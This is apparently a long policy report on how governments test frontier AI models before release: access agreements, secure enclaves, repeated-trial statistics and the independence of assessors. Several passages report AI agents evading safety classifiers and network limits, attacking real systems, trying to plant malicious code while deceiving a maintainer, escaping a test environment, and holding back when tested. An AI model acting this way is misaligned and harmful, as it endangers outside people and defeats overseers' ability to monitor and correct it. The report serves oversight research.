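On 3 August the White House said that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House had met the 1 August deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen them. The metrics were also secret, and the White House did not say when companies would start using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported an official's statement that talks on next steps were under way. The announcement therefore showed that the agencies had agreed on a framework, but not that they had tested a model under it.

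Some informal review had already taken place. De Mooy describes eight weeks of review without published criteria or time limits, in which companies probably judged that resisting the government would be worse for them than complying. OpenAI gave only approved organisations access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks before releasing it more widely. De Mooy criticises the process but accepts that governments can reasonably review models with advanced cyber capabilities before release.

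By late August the NSA had taken a key role in the testing programme. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director said it wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part. On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists wrote that the order still gave no public definition of a covered frontier model.

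A secret threshold could work very well, since the NSA can compare a model with attacks that nobody else has seen. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned in July that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers stayed out, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short. The order also relies on existing budgets. And if federal systems hold sensitive details of several companies' models, those systems become an attractive target for thieves.

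The government also wants to use the models it assesses. In a memorandum issued three days after the order, the president told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

### What only the developer sees

A government that receives a finished model for 30 days did not see most of its development. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 5 from different points in training and looked at the trend as well as the final result. Anthropic could also test a version without safeguards and compare it with Mythos 5, a more capable model. A developer can share such versions with a government, but the government may not know which ones exist.

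One of these comparisons shows why a developer's knowledge is both valuable and dangerous. Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated biology tests, and sometimes slightly better. The company then asked each model to plan and run a 24-hour protein-design campaign with a $10,000 budget. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early snapshot of Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work. In one run it produced 17 unranked designs after abandoning part of the goal, and in the other it produced nothing.

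An outside tester with a fixed set of questions might never have found this weakness. But Anthropic used it as evidence that Opus 5 did not cross the higher weapons threshold, based on one run of Mythos 5 and two of Opus 5. The company had also skipped expert red-teaming and trials with human participants because it judged that Opus 5 did not go beyond Mythos 5. That judgement may well have been right, but it favoured Anthropic, which had a model to release, and an independent assessor might have asked for more runs.

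Developers also see how their models behave in daily work inside the company. Anthropic found that Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to use a service illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish its tasks rather than pursue a goal of its own. The company also checks whether AI has doubled the pace of its own AI research, which outsiders would find very hard to judge.

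This information matters most for loss of control. A model could do serious damage inside a company months before anyone outside receives it, and if the developer only uses it internally, the release that ends the order's 30-day period never comes. Intelligence on hostile groups helps little when the possible attacker is the model itself. The best evidence is in the developer's training records and internal logs, which a government assessor can study only if the company shares them or the law requires it to.

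## How is a frontier model tested securely?

A developer that lends out an unreleased model doesn't want anyone to copy it, and the agency testing the model doesn't want anyone to study its test questions. Usually one of them has to accept the risk, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Either the developer sends its model to the agency, or the agency sends its questions to the developer.

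The developer mainly worries about protecting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's permission and remove its safeguards. The government has to keep its test questions away from adversaries and out of models' training data. Once a model has trained on the questions, they are useless as a test because it may remember the answers. Xu and colleagues found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of the 31 models they examined (cited in Trask, Messing and colleagues, *Double Blind Evals*, 2026).

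### From the agreement to the report

Before CAISI can test whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon, it has to agree with the developer on the scope of the test, including which dangers the testers may look for, which version of the model they will get and for how long. For cyber tests, the White House order calls for rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The rule on use could matter a great deal, because without it an agency given a powerful hacking model to test might use it in its own operations. The order left the details to a voluntary framework, which the administration had still not published by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

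The two sides also have to settle how the testers will reach the model:

| Form of access | What the assessor can do | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | Send questions and read the answers, with the safeguards on | The developer could see the questions |
| Interface to a version with fewer safeguards | Find out what the model could do if someone stripped its protections | The developer could see the questions, and a thief could misuse the access |
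| Weights | Run the model privately, examine its internal workings and repeat a test exactly | Someone could steal the model from the assessor |

A good assessment of misuse needs both kinds of interface. The unprotected interface shows how much help the model could give, and the protected one shows how hard an attacker would have to work to get that help. An assessor may also want documents. METR (2026), for example, reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work.

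Developers have some reason to be nervous about outside access. METR (2026) disclosed that someone had stolen one of its API keys, the passwords that let a program use a company's models. METR found no further damage, but it tightened its rules on keeping credentials outside its own systems and added alerts for unusual spending. The company that issued a stolen key can cancel it, but nobody can recall a stolen copy of the weights, which helps explain why developers rarely share them. Trask and colleagues write that evaluators who get the weights tend to have close ties to the developer, for instance as its employees. They know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights just to keep a test secret.

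A test may run on the developer's computers, the assessor's computers or a classified network, and this choice also determines who can take part. If the questions are classified, everyone who reads them needs a clearance, and anyone who reads the answers may need one too. A company engineer without a clearance could not look at the screen to find out why the model had stopped responding. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) for cyber assessments, partly because it expects them to already have the secure facilities and technical staff needed.

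The assessor should log every question, answer and action, along with the exact version and settings of the model. Without those records, nobody can repeat a surprising result or find out afterwards what an AI agent did. But the logs contain both sides' secrets, and if the test runs on the developer's servers, the developer could have a copy. A contract can forbid the developer to keep one, but Trask and colleagues point out that the assessor has to trust the developer to comply, and that test questions could still be used in later training by accident.

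The results then go back to the developer, which may need them to fix a weakness. The White House order tells agencies to share their cyber assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which gives officials wide discretion to withhold information. A developer whose staff lack clearances might learn only that its model gave dangerous help with a certain kind of task, without seeing the question or the answer.

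Finally, the assessor gives up its access or deletes its copy of the model, and the developer deletes any record of the questions. Neither can easily verify that the other has. Deleting everything also makes later disputes impossible to settle. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, they could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. METR now wants outside experts who investigate such incidents to be able to run the models themselves, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

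### What CAISI has disclosed about its agreements

By May 2026, CAISI had agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in August 2024, and the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI were new. CAISI later renegotiated the two older agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Meta was not among the five, although Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described them as covering every major American frontier developer.

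The agreements provide for tests before release, assessments after release, and joint research. Specialists from other agencies may take part in the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) says the company is cooperating partly because tests for national-security risks depend on expertise that only CAISI, UK AISI and their partner agencies have.

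Much less is public about what happens in these tests. When NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, it did not name the models or break the total down by developer or type of danger. Forty evaluations could mean one test each of 40 models or several tests each of a dozen. NIST also did not report how long CAISI had each model, how many of the tests were classified, or whether any result had led a developer to delay a release. The count is good evidence that CAISI regularly gets access to models, but it reveals little about how thoroughly CAISI tests them.

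Even the location of the testing is uncertain. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that CAISI would test the models in classified environments. NIST said only that the agreements "support" such testing, which could mean that CAISI does it routinely, rarely or not yet.

### Isolated networks and secure enclaves

The most straightforward way to protect the government's questions is for the developer to install the model on a classified network with no internet connection, where the testers can use it. The company can't watch them, and a foreign hacker would find it hard to reach the weights. But the developer has to trust officials not to copy the model. The network also needs enough specialised chips to run it, and security staff have to check whatever goes in or out, so the developer can't quickly replace a faulty version. Imitating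 a real attacker is also harder when the model can't look anything up or download ordinary software.

A secure enclave could reduce the need for trust. It is a protected part of a computer in which the chips encrypt everything they hold in memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chips can also produce a signed fingerprint of the software they are running. Trask and colleagues use this to build a test in which neither side sees the other's secrets:

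1. The developer and the assessor agree on the test, and one of them rents an enclave from a cloud company. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers over it.
2. Both sides check the fingerprint to make sure that the enclave is running the software they agreed on.
3. If they need to, they exchange mock versions of the model and the questions, so that each can write its code without seeing the other's real material.
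4. Each side uploads its secret material and its code. It can black out parts of the code that contain trade secrets, and a program checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
5. Both sides review and approve the code. The enclave then runs the test and sends the results to whoever they have agreed should receive them.

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for this purpose, first tried the idea with UK AISI and Anthropic in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which used no real secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the government's questions. The two sides shared a log of everything that happened. After sending the results, the enclave shut down and removed what was left in it. The process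 took 28 minutes. Moving the material and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought such methods had to become much more efficient to be practical for frontier models. By November Trask, Messing and colleagues had tested a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with questions that were actually secret. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects including weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts. According to OpenMined, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

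These tests are real progress, but the evaluators still had to trust Google more than they would in an ideal design. An enclave's protection depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not working together to break it. In these tests, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that verified the fingerprint. AVERI accepted this arrangement, although it could not inspect everything that ran because some of Google's code was proprietary. Trask and colleagues, half of whom work for Google, disclose both the code AVERI could not inspect and Google's role in the verification.

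The tests also used a single graphics chip, while the largest models need many. Spreading a model over many chips creates more ways for its secrets to leak, because even the timing of messages between the chips could reveal something about its design. Enclaves are also better suited to a fixed list of questions than to an expert who changes tactics after every answer, since both sides have to approve the code in advance. And an enclave doesn't by itself prove that the developer loaded the same model it later releases. Someone would have to compare the two sets of weights, or at least their fingerprints.

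In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined on methods of this kind (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). It covers tests in which the model, the data or the questions must stay confidential, including for national security reasons. But as examples of what researchers might measure, NIST gave effects on workers and productivity, so weapons tests may not come first. Other privacy-preserving methods compute directly on encrypted data and don't require trust in a chip maker, but they are still far too slow for large models.

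### What ten failed attempts can show

A model can fail at a task once and succeed the next time, so testers have to decide how many times to repeat each task. If a model tries to break into a simulated network 10 times and fails every time, it could still be capable of succeeding fairly often. A model with a 26% chance of success on each attempt would have about a 5% chance of failing all 10, since (1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05.

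Statisticians call 26% the upper bound at 95% confidence. For *n* failures in a row, the bound is:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Attempts, all of them failures | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A 30-day window can be tight for a test of this kind. If each attempt takes a day and the testers can run ten at once, they could make 300 attempts in that time, enough to bring the bound for one task down to 1%. But covering 20 tasks would leave only 15 attempts at each, and a model that failed every attempt could still have an 18% chance of success at any one task. The testers would also need time to set up the test, read the logs and write the report.

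How low a model's success rate needs to be depends on how easily an attacker can try again after failing. A hacker who can try 300 times without getting caught has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once with a model that works 1% of the time. Someone who needs weeks and rare materials for each attempt to grow a pathogen gets far less help from the same model.

The calculation assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would for a real attacker. A model that recognises a test and holds back could fail all 60 attempts and still be dangerous. More attempts of the same kind wouldn't reveal this, because the model could hold back in those too. According to an AI-written summary on the news site PulseAugur, METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report raised the related concern that a model's awareness of being tested could weaken tests of its alignment, meaning whether it does what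 its developers intend.

Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. NIST warns that agents able to access the internet or run code can find unintended ways to complete a task, and says that other evaluators have already caught models cheating. To deal with both problems, testers can make the conditions more realistic and read the logs instead of relying on the final score. But more realistic tests are often more dangerous, because they may give the model real tools and a connection to the outside world.

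### When a test reaches real people

An assessor that asks for a model without safeguards becomes responsible for protecting everyone outside the test from it. In 2026, UK AISI found that it had not done this well enough. Its *Incident Report* describes a cyber evaluation in July in which seven models made 122 attempts at challenges on two simulated networks. UK AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure what a capable attacker could do with the models.

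In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive one of its maintainers, who refused the code. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

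Staff noticed the behaviour on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. UK AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this evaluation as it ran. It found that faulty instructions had made some tasks look impossible to complete within the permitted scope. This may have encouraged the agents to look for other routes, but it can't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs an agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed to finish the task properly.

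A small test can easily miss rare behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one of its 35 runs. If that was its true rate, a test of ten runs would have missed the misbehaviour about 75% of the time. The rate is uncertain because the runs weren't fully independent, since one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. UK AISI also couldn't tell how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. An agent that thought it was in a fictional exercise may have behaved worse than it would in ordinary use, so the incident doesn't measure the risk of similar behaviour outside tests.

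Anthropic's cyber tests failed in a different way. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reported that the company told its models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, a private contractor, had left them connected. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found six in which models had gained unauthorised access, affecting the systems of three organisations. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explained that one cause was the name of an invented company in a test, which happened to match a real internet domain.

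Irregular also ran the test environments in which models from Meta and OpenAI reached real systems, according to EDRM (2026), and an Irregular spokesperson attributed Meta's incident to the same fault as Anthropic's. Three competing developers had relied on one contractor and were affected by its mistake. A government that used the same firm for its tests could have been affected too.

Even a properly isolated environment may not contain a very capable model. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models had escaped from their test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, as Anthropic recounts in its own disclosure. An assessor therefore needs a second line of defence, such as live monitoring.

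The testers have since changed their procedures. UK AISI now requires staff to justify giving a model internet access, and it is building tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It is also adding checks that tasks can be solved as intended, searching past evaluations for similar behaviour, and arranging a review by METR. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic suspended its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its search, and notified the affected organisations four days later. CTech reported that Irregular had disabled the faulty evaluation, added safeguards and had people review more of the models' behaviour.

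It is harder to know whether everyone has found all the incidents. Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, only in August, when it was gathering transcripts to share with METR and noticed a set its first search had missed. Irregular did not disclose how many incidents it had found, and The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reported that security experts criticised the company for leaving key questions unanswered.

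Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible attitude for everyone involved in a test, because a developer, a contractor and an assessor can each assume that another has checked the internet connection. The evaluation agreement should name the person who makes that check before the test starts and the person who can stop the test.

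## Can an assessor be independent if it needs the industry's models, staff and goodwill?

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can make a developer hand over an unreleased model. A company that dislikes a test can leave the programme, and the assessor then has to wait for the public release of the company's next model. Both institutes also recruit from the companies they assess. A developer could influence a finding without asking anyone to change a report, through its control of access, people who move between the two sides, or the assessor's shortage of money.

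### Access that a developer can withdraw

Suppose CAISI wants thirty days with a new model and the company offers seven. CAISI can refuse and learn nothing, or accept and run a weaker test. If the testers tried one task ten times a day and the model failed every time, they could truthfully report that it had never succeeded, whether they had seven days or thirty. But thirty days of failures would rule out a success rate above 1%, while seven days would rule out only a rate above about 4%.

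A developer can narrow the scope of an assessment in the same way, for instance by offering the finished model but none of the versions it uses internally. Testers who expect to need the company's help again in a few months have a reason not to object. METR and Redwood Research admitted to a similar worry after investigating OpenAI.

Leading developers agreed at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 that governments should test models before release, but Politico reported the following April that most had not yet let the British institute do so. CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations suggests that access to models has since become routine for at least some companies.

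A foreign assessor may also need the cooperation of the developer's own government. The EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos after American export-control orders, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP story in The New Indian Express. An EU official admitted anonymously that this could happen again. The story links the delay to the orders and does not report that Anthropic refused, so the EU could have faced the same delay even with a willing company.

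### Testers who used to work for developers

Several of the institutes' best-known staff came from the companies whose models they assess. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead OpenAI's alignment work, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Collin Burns, who lost the job of CAISI director after four days, had been a researcher at Anthropic. In Britain, Jade Leung, who also advises the prime minister on AI, worked at OpenAI before becoming UK AISI's chief technology officer. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming its chief scientist. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, moved in the other direction, joining Anthropic in 2025.

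People who have worked at AI companies know things that are hard to learn elsewhere, such as which internal records a developer keeps and where its tests tend to be weak. A government that refused to hire them would have few alternatives. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Researchers who stay in universities often depend on companies for computing power, which influences the questions they ask. Governments can also recruit from intelligence agencies, and UK AISI's interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. But GCHQ has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking.

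A tester who used to work for an AI company might still own shares in it or accept its assumptions about which dangers are realistic. The hope of a future job there could matter more, because the tester's work can still affect their chances of getting it. Research on other agencies is mixed. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. But in 2015, Ed deHaan and colleagues studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission and found that those who later left for private law firms had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps because winning cases showed employers their skill. They also found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

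AI testers can also build a reputation by finding flaws the developer missed, which would make them more like the lawyers. But few people will notice a lenient evaluation if nobody publishes it, just as few notice one lenient patent decision among thousands. Since CAISI stopped publishing its research, its staff have had less chance to become known for being tough.

### Ten million dollars or fifteen

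Press reports give two figures for CAISI's budget because one includes a loan. Congress appropriated $10 million for the year. CAISI also received a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects at federal agencies.

| | ABC News | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's yearly funding | $10 million | About $15 million, including half the loan |
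| UK AISI's funding in comparison | About eight times as much | Almost six times as much |
| Implied British budget | About $80 million | Just under $90 million |

The two accounts therefore roughly agree about Britain. The lower American figure is a better guide to what CAISI can count on, because the loan runs out. Even with more than three times as many staff as CAISI, UK AISI has up to about twice as much money per employee to spend on salaries, computers and new tests.

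An underfunded assessor may depend on developers for computing power, tests and technical help that it could buy or build with more money. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News. More money would make CAISI less dependent on developers, whatever OpenAI's motives. But an assessor that needs a company it assesses to lobby for its budget still depends on that company, which can stop lobbying.

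Congress has been cautious so far. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June on a bill to write CAISI into law. The bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, according to Transformer, which reports that lawmakers had wanted closer to $100 million. A procedural rule stopped them from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee.

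### Can CAISI both help companies and judge them?

CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, and Hatheway objects that an independent evaluator would not describe itself this way. But the role has advantages, because companies talk more freely to people who help them. In 2025 OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI's testers found that an attacker could take control of a session, and OpenAI fixed the weakness within one business day. A more adversarial inspector might have had to wait for the public release.

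But an assessor that has helped a company may end up judging its own advice. A tester who has spent a month helping to design safeguards will find it uncomfortable to report that they don't work. CAISI could reduce this problem by having different people do the advising and the testing. It could also record the first test's result before anyone makes repairs, so that later readers can see the original flaw and whether the repair worked.

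Helping a company fix a dangerous flaw is compatible with the public's interest in safety. Promoting the company's products creates a deeper conflict, as it did when the Atomic Energy Commission promoted reactors. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose main mission is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity", so some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy, Defense or State Department, according to two people who spoke to Transformer. But the Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and the military buys their models. A move would replace one conflict of interest with another, though it might bring better facilities.

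### What the EU can demand

The EU has gone much further than Britain or the United States in removing a developer's right to refuse an evaluation. *Article 92* of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model if other information is not enough to establish whether the developer is obeying the law. The Office can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate a systemic risk. In both cases, it must first consult a board of member states. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code.

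A developer that obstructs an evaluation or ignores a request for information faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% would be €600 million.

The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), would prevent several of the ways in which a developer could weaken a test:

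- The Commission can demand the model's weights, the infrastructure it runs on and every level of access that the company gives its own employees.
- It sets the deadline and can specify how fast the connection must be, so a developer can't comply by offering one too slow for a serious test.
- It can make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers did.
- Before it appoints an expert, it has to consider any contracts that the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months, along with shared ownership, management, staff and resources.
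- A developer can object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on those grounds only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the legal criteria.

These powers have gaps. The Commission must specify what it wants, but the developer knows best which versions of a model exist. Asking for the same access as an employee would help, but someone would still have to search through all the material. The AI Office has about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express, and they have many other duties. Article 92 also doesn't require the AI Office to test every new model before release.

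A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, which gives it a reason to open an evaluation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the panel, 31 of its 60 members, to support an alert. A third of the members can ask for information about a developer's model, but the AI Office can refuse, so a few worried experts can't force it to investigate.

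### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers took effect. In one set, it asked developers about safety, security, independent outside evaluations and how they monitor released models. It sent another set, about copyright and training data, to more than 30 companies. The documents were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, considers misleading in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

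The European Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from November, says the Commission wanted to know about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. The scientific panel contributed some of the questions.

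These events have exposed a disagreement over whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape from a test (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Four members of the European Parliament argue that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". A Commission spokesman replied that the EU can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects its internal market. If the lawmakers are right, the Commission can demand the weights of a model on sale in Europe but may have no power over a more dangerous one that a company uses only internally.

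The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until it uses them, it has to rely mainly on what developers tell it. A request for information is much weaker than a compulsory demand for a model's weights, which a developer might fight in court.

The EU also depends on American technology in general. The official who spoke to AFP admitted that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies. A legal right of access removes the developer's veto, but a government may still be reluctant to use that right.

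### American bills for compulsory testing

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department and bar developers from deploying the most advanced models unless they took part. The department could demand code, training data and weights. Deploying a model without complying would bring a fine of at least $1 million a day. The minimum fine for a full year would be $365 million, which might not deter a company with tens of billions in revenue.

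Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have drafted a milder bill, which relies on private auditors. CAISI would license the auditors, and frontier developers would have to employ one. But developers would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, according to Transformer.

Compulsory testing could make companies less forthcoming in other ways. Their lawyers might review every answer, and engineers might stop volunteering information. Nuclear regulation suggests that legal powers and daily cooperation can coexist. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, where they have a legal right of access and work alongside the operator's staff. It limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant, because people who work together for years tend to become friends.

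### Shares, recusal and future jobs

Conflict-of-interest rules can address some of the risks of hiring from developers. American federal employees can be prosecuted for working on a matter that affects their own finances, unless they have a waiver or the law exempts the interest. If they have to sell shares to avoid a conflict, they can often defer tax on the gains. In Britain, the technology investor Ian Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build AI models when he became chair of the taskforce that later became UK AISI.

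An assessor with $1 million in a developer's shares would lose $50,000 if an alarming finding cut the share price by 5%. Selling the shares removes this incentive to play down risks, but it doesn't remove loyalty to former colleagues, which recusal is meant to address. Federal employees generally have to avoid matters involving a former employer for a year, but their agency can authorise them to take part. A small office will be tempted to grant this permission often. If half of a ten-person team came from one developer, strict recusal would leave that company's models to be tested by the five people who know least about them.

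The EU's scientific panel shows how hard it is to find experts without ties to AI developers. During their two-year terms, members may not work for a developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish declarations of interest. But the European Commission's list of members includes Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which has since agreed to assess OpenAI from inside the company. The rule covers an expert's own contracts but doesn't clearly cover those of the expert's organisation. This isn't evidence that Hobbhahn is biased. A stricter rule would exclude many of the people who have tested frontier models.

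The panel's rules also don't require people to wait before moving from a developer to the panel, or from the panel to a developer. American rules restrict former officials from representing a company to the government, but most can take a job at the company immediately. A cooling-off period would prevent such immediate moves, but if CAISI paid twenty departing testers $200,000 each to stay away from developers for a year, it would spend $4 million, more than a quarter of its current funding. An unpaid ban would discourage good people from applying. A cheaper rule would bar testers only from joining companies whose models they had recently tested.

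Secure long-term pay would reduce the pressure on staff to look for their next job. Governments can't match the shares that developers offer, but they only need to keep enough good people who would rather stay. An office whose funding and leadership are in doubt every year will struggle to do that.

### Tests that need no permission

An assessor can buy access to a released model like any other customer and test it without telling the developer. Such tests would show whether the safeguards the company demonstrated before release still work, and whether the public model behaves like the one testers received. In the Gujarat experiment, unannounced second measurements helped keep auditors honest.

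The Volkswagen scandal is another encouraging precedent. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official laboratory tests because their software detected the tests and reduced emissions. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University reported on road tests of ordinary cars, which they had run without needing Volkswagen's permission. One Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. AI models that detect evaluations create a similar problem, so tests that resemble ordinary use are valuable for them too.

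Secret tests of AI models have limits. A company might block the testers' account for jailbreaking unless it had agreed to such tests in advance, and testers can't turn off the safeguards through the ordinary interface. By the time they find any serious danger, the model is already on sale. Open-weight models are much easier to test without permission.

Bollinger and colleagues looked for signs of loss of control that outsiders could detect without developers' help. After interviewing 14 practitioners, they mainly recommended that monitors collect conversations in which users have noticed a model deceiving or disobeying them, watch for AI systems making unexpected connections or copying themselves to other computers, and compare what a system claims to have done with what it did. A British research centre has already documented hundreds of incidents from published conversations.

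However, outside monitors can't see some of the most revealing evidence, such as a company's internal logs. Bollinger and colleagues rate unexpected connections and copying as hard to detect unless a regulator provides access. They also say they can't check their framework against a real case of loss of control, because nobody has confirmed one. Outside monitoring is therefore useful for challenging a developer's account, but it can't replace access to the company's systems.

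### How much capture has anyone shown?

Critics who say developers have captured CAISI mostly infer this from its dependence on them. Some told the Associated Press that CAISI's findings could be altered or muted in deference to technology companies, but the story on ABC News gives no example. The documented interference came from the administration, which stopped the publication of CAISI's reports and removed Burns, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. Technology companies may have influenced some of these decisions, but they would have done so through the administration rather than through the dependence critics usually describe.

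Assessors have also reported unwelcome results. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showing that publicly available jailbreaks routinely defeated its built-in safeguards. UK AISI's report on its July 2026 cyber tests named the Anthropic and OpenAI models that had misbehaved.

More recently, OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI, according to Transformer. Britain's larger budget may explain the difference, or CAISI may have reported its findings confidentially. The developers wrote these documents and chose which findings to include.

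Most of these findings concerned flaws that a company could try to fix while still selling the model. A developer gives up little by thanking an institute for finding a bug. A warning that a model should wait six months would test the assessor's independence much better, but NIST has not disclosed whether a CAISI finding has ever delayed a release.

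## Who can check an assessment that is secret?

Only people with security clearances may read a secret risk assessment, so the government that made it also decides who may check it. If the assessment were published, anyone who doubted it could look for mistakes.

In peer review, experts who did not do the work look for errors in it. Suppose the NSA concludes that a new model would hardly help criminals break into hospital networks. Reviewers would need to test five parts of that conclusion:

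- Threat model: did the analysts consider criminals who would change their methods once they had the model?
- Method: did the testers give the model the tools and the number of attempts that a real gang would have?
- Data: do the simulated networks resemble the ones that hospitals use?
- Inference: does failure in a simulation justify a conclusion about real hospitals?
- Stated uncertainty: if the analysts put the chance of serious help at 5%, could the same evidence support 30%?

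The threat model and the data may include intelligence about real criminals, so checking them often requires access to secrets. A statistician without a clearance could check much of the rest of the assessment from a good description of how the analysts worked.

### Four ways to review secret work

A government can give a panel of outside experts security clearance to read the assessment. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, has advised the American government on classified questions since 1960. A panel like this can test all five parts, but officials usually choose its members and decide how much they may publish.

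Another option is to give the same secrets to a rival government team. The weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's warhead work, and each has the skill and a professional motive to find the other's mistakes. But officials can also pick a rival team for its opinions. In 1976 the CIA shared its intelligence on Soviet weapons with Team B, a panel of outsiders known to take a darker view of the Soviet Union than the agency did. When the panel found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, it suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. Many of the panel's fears were exaggerated.

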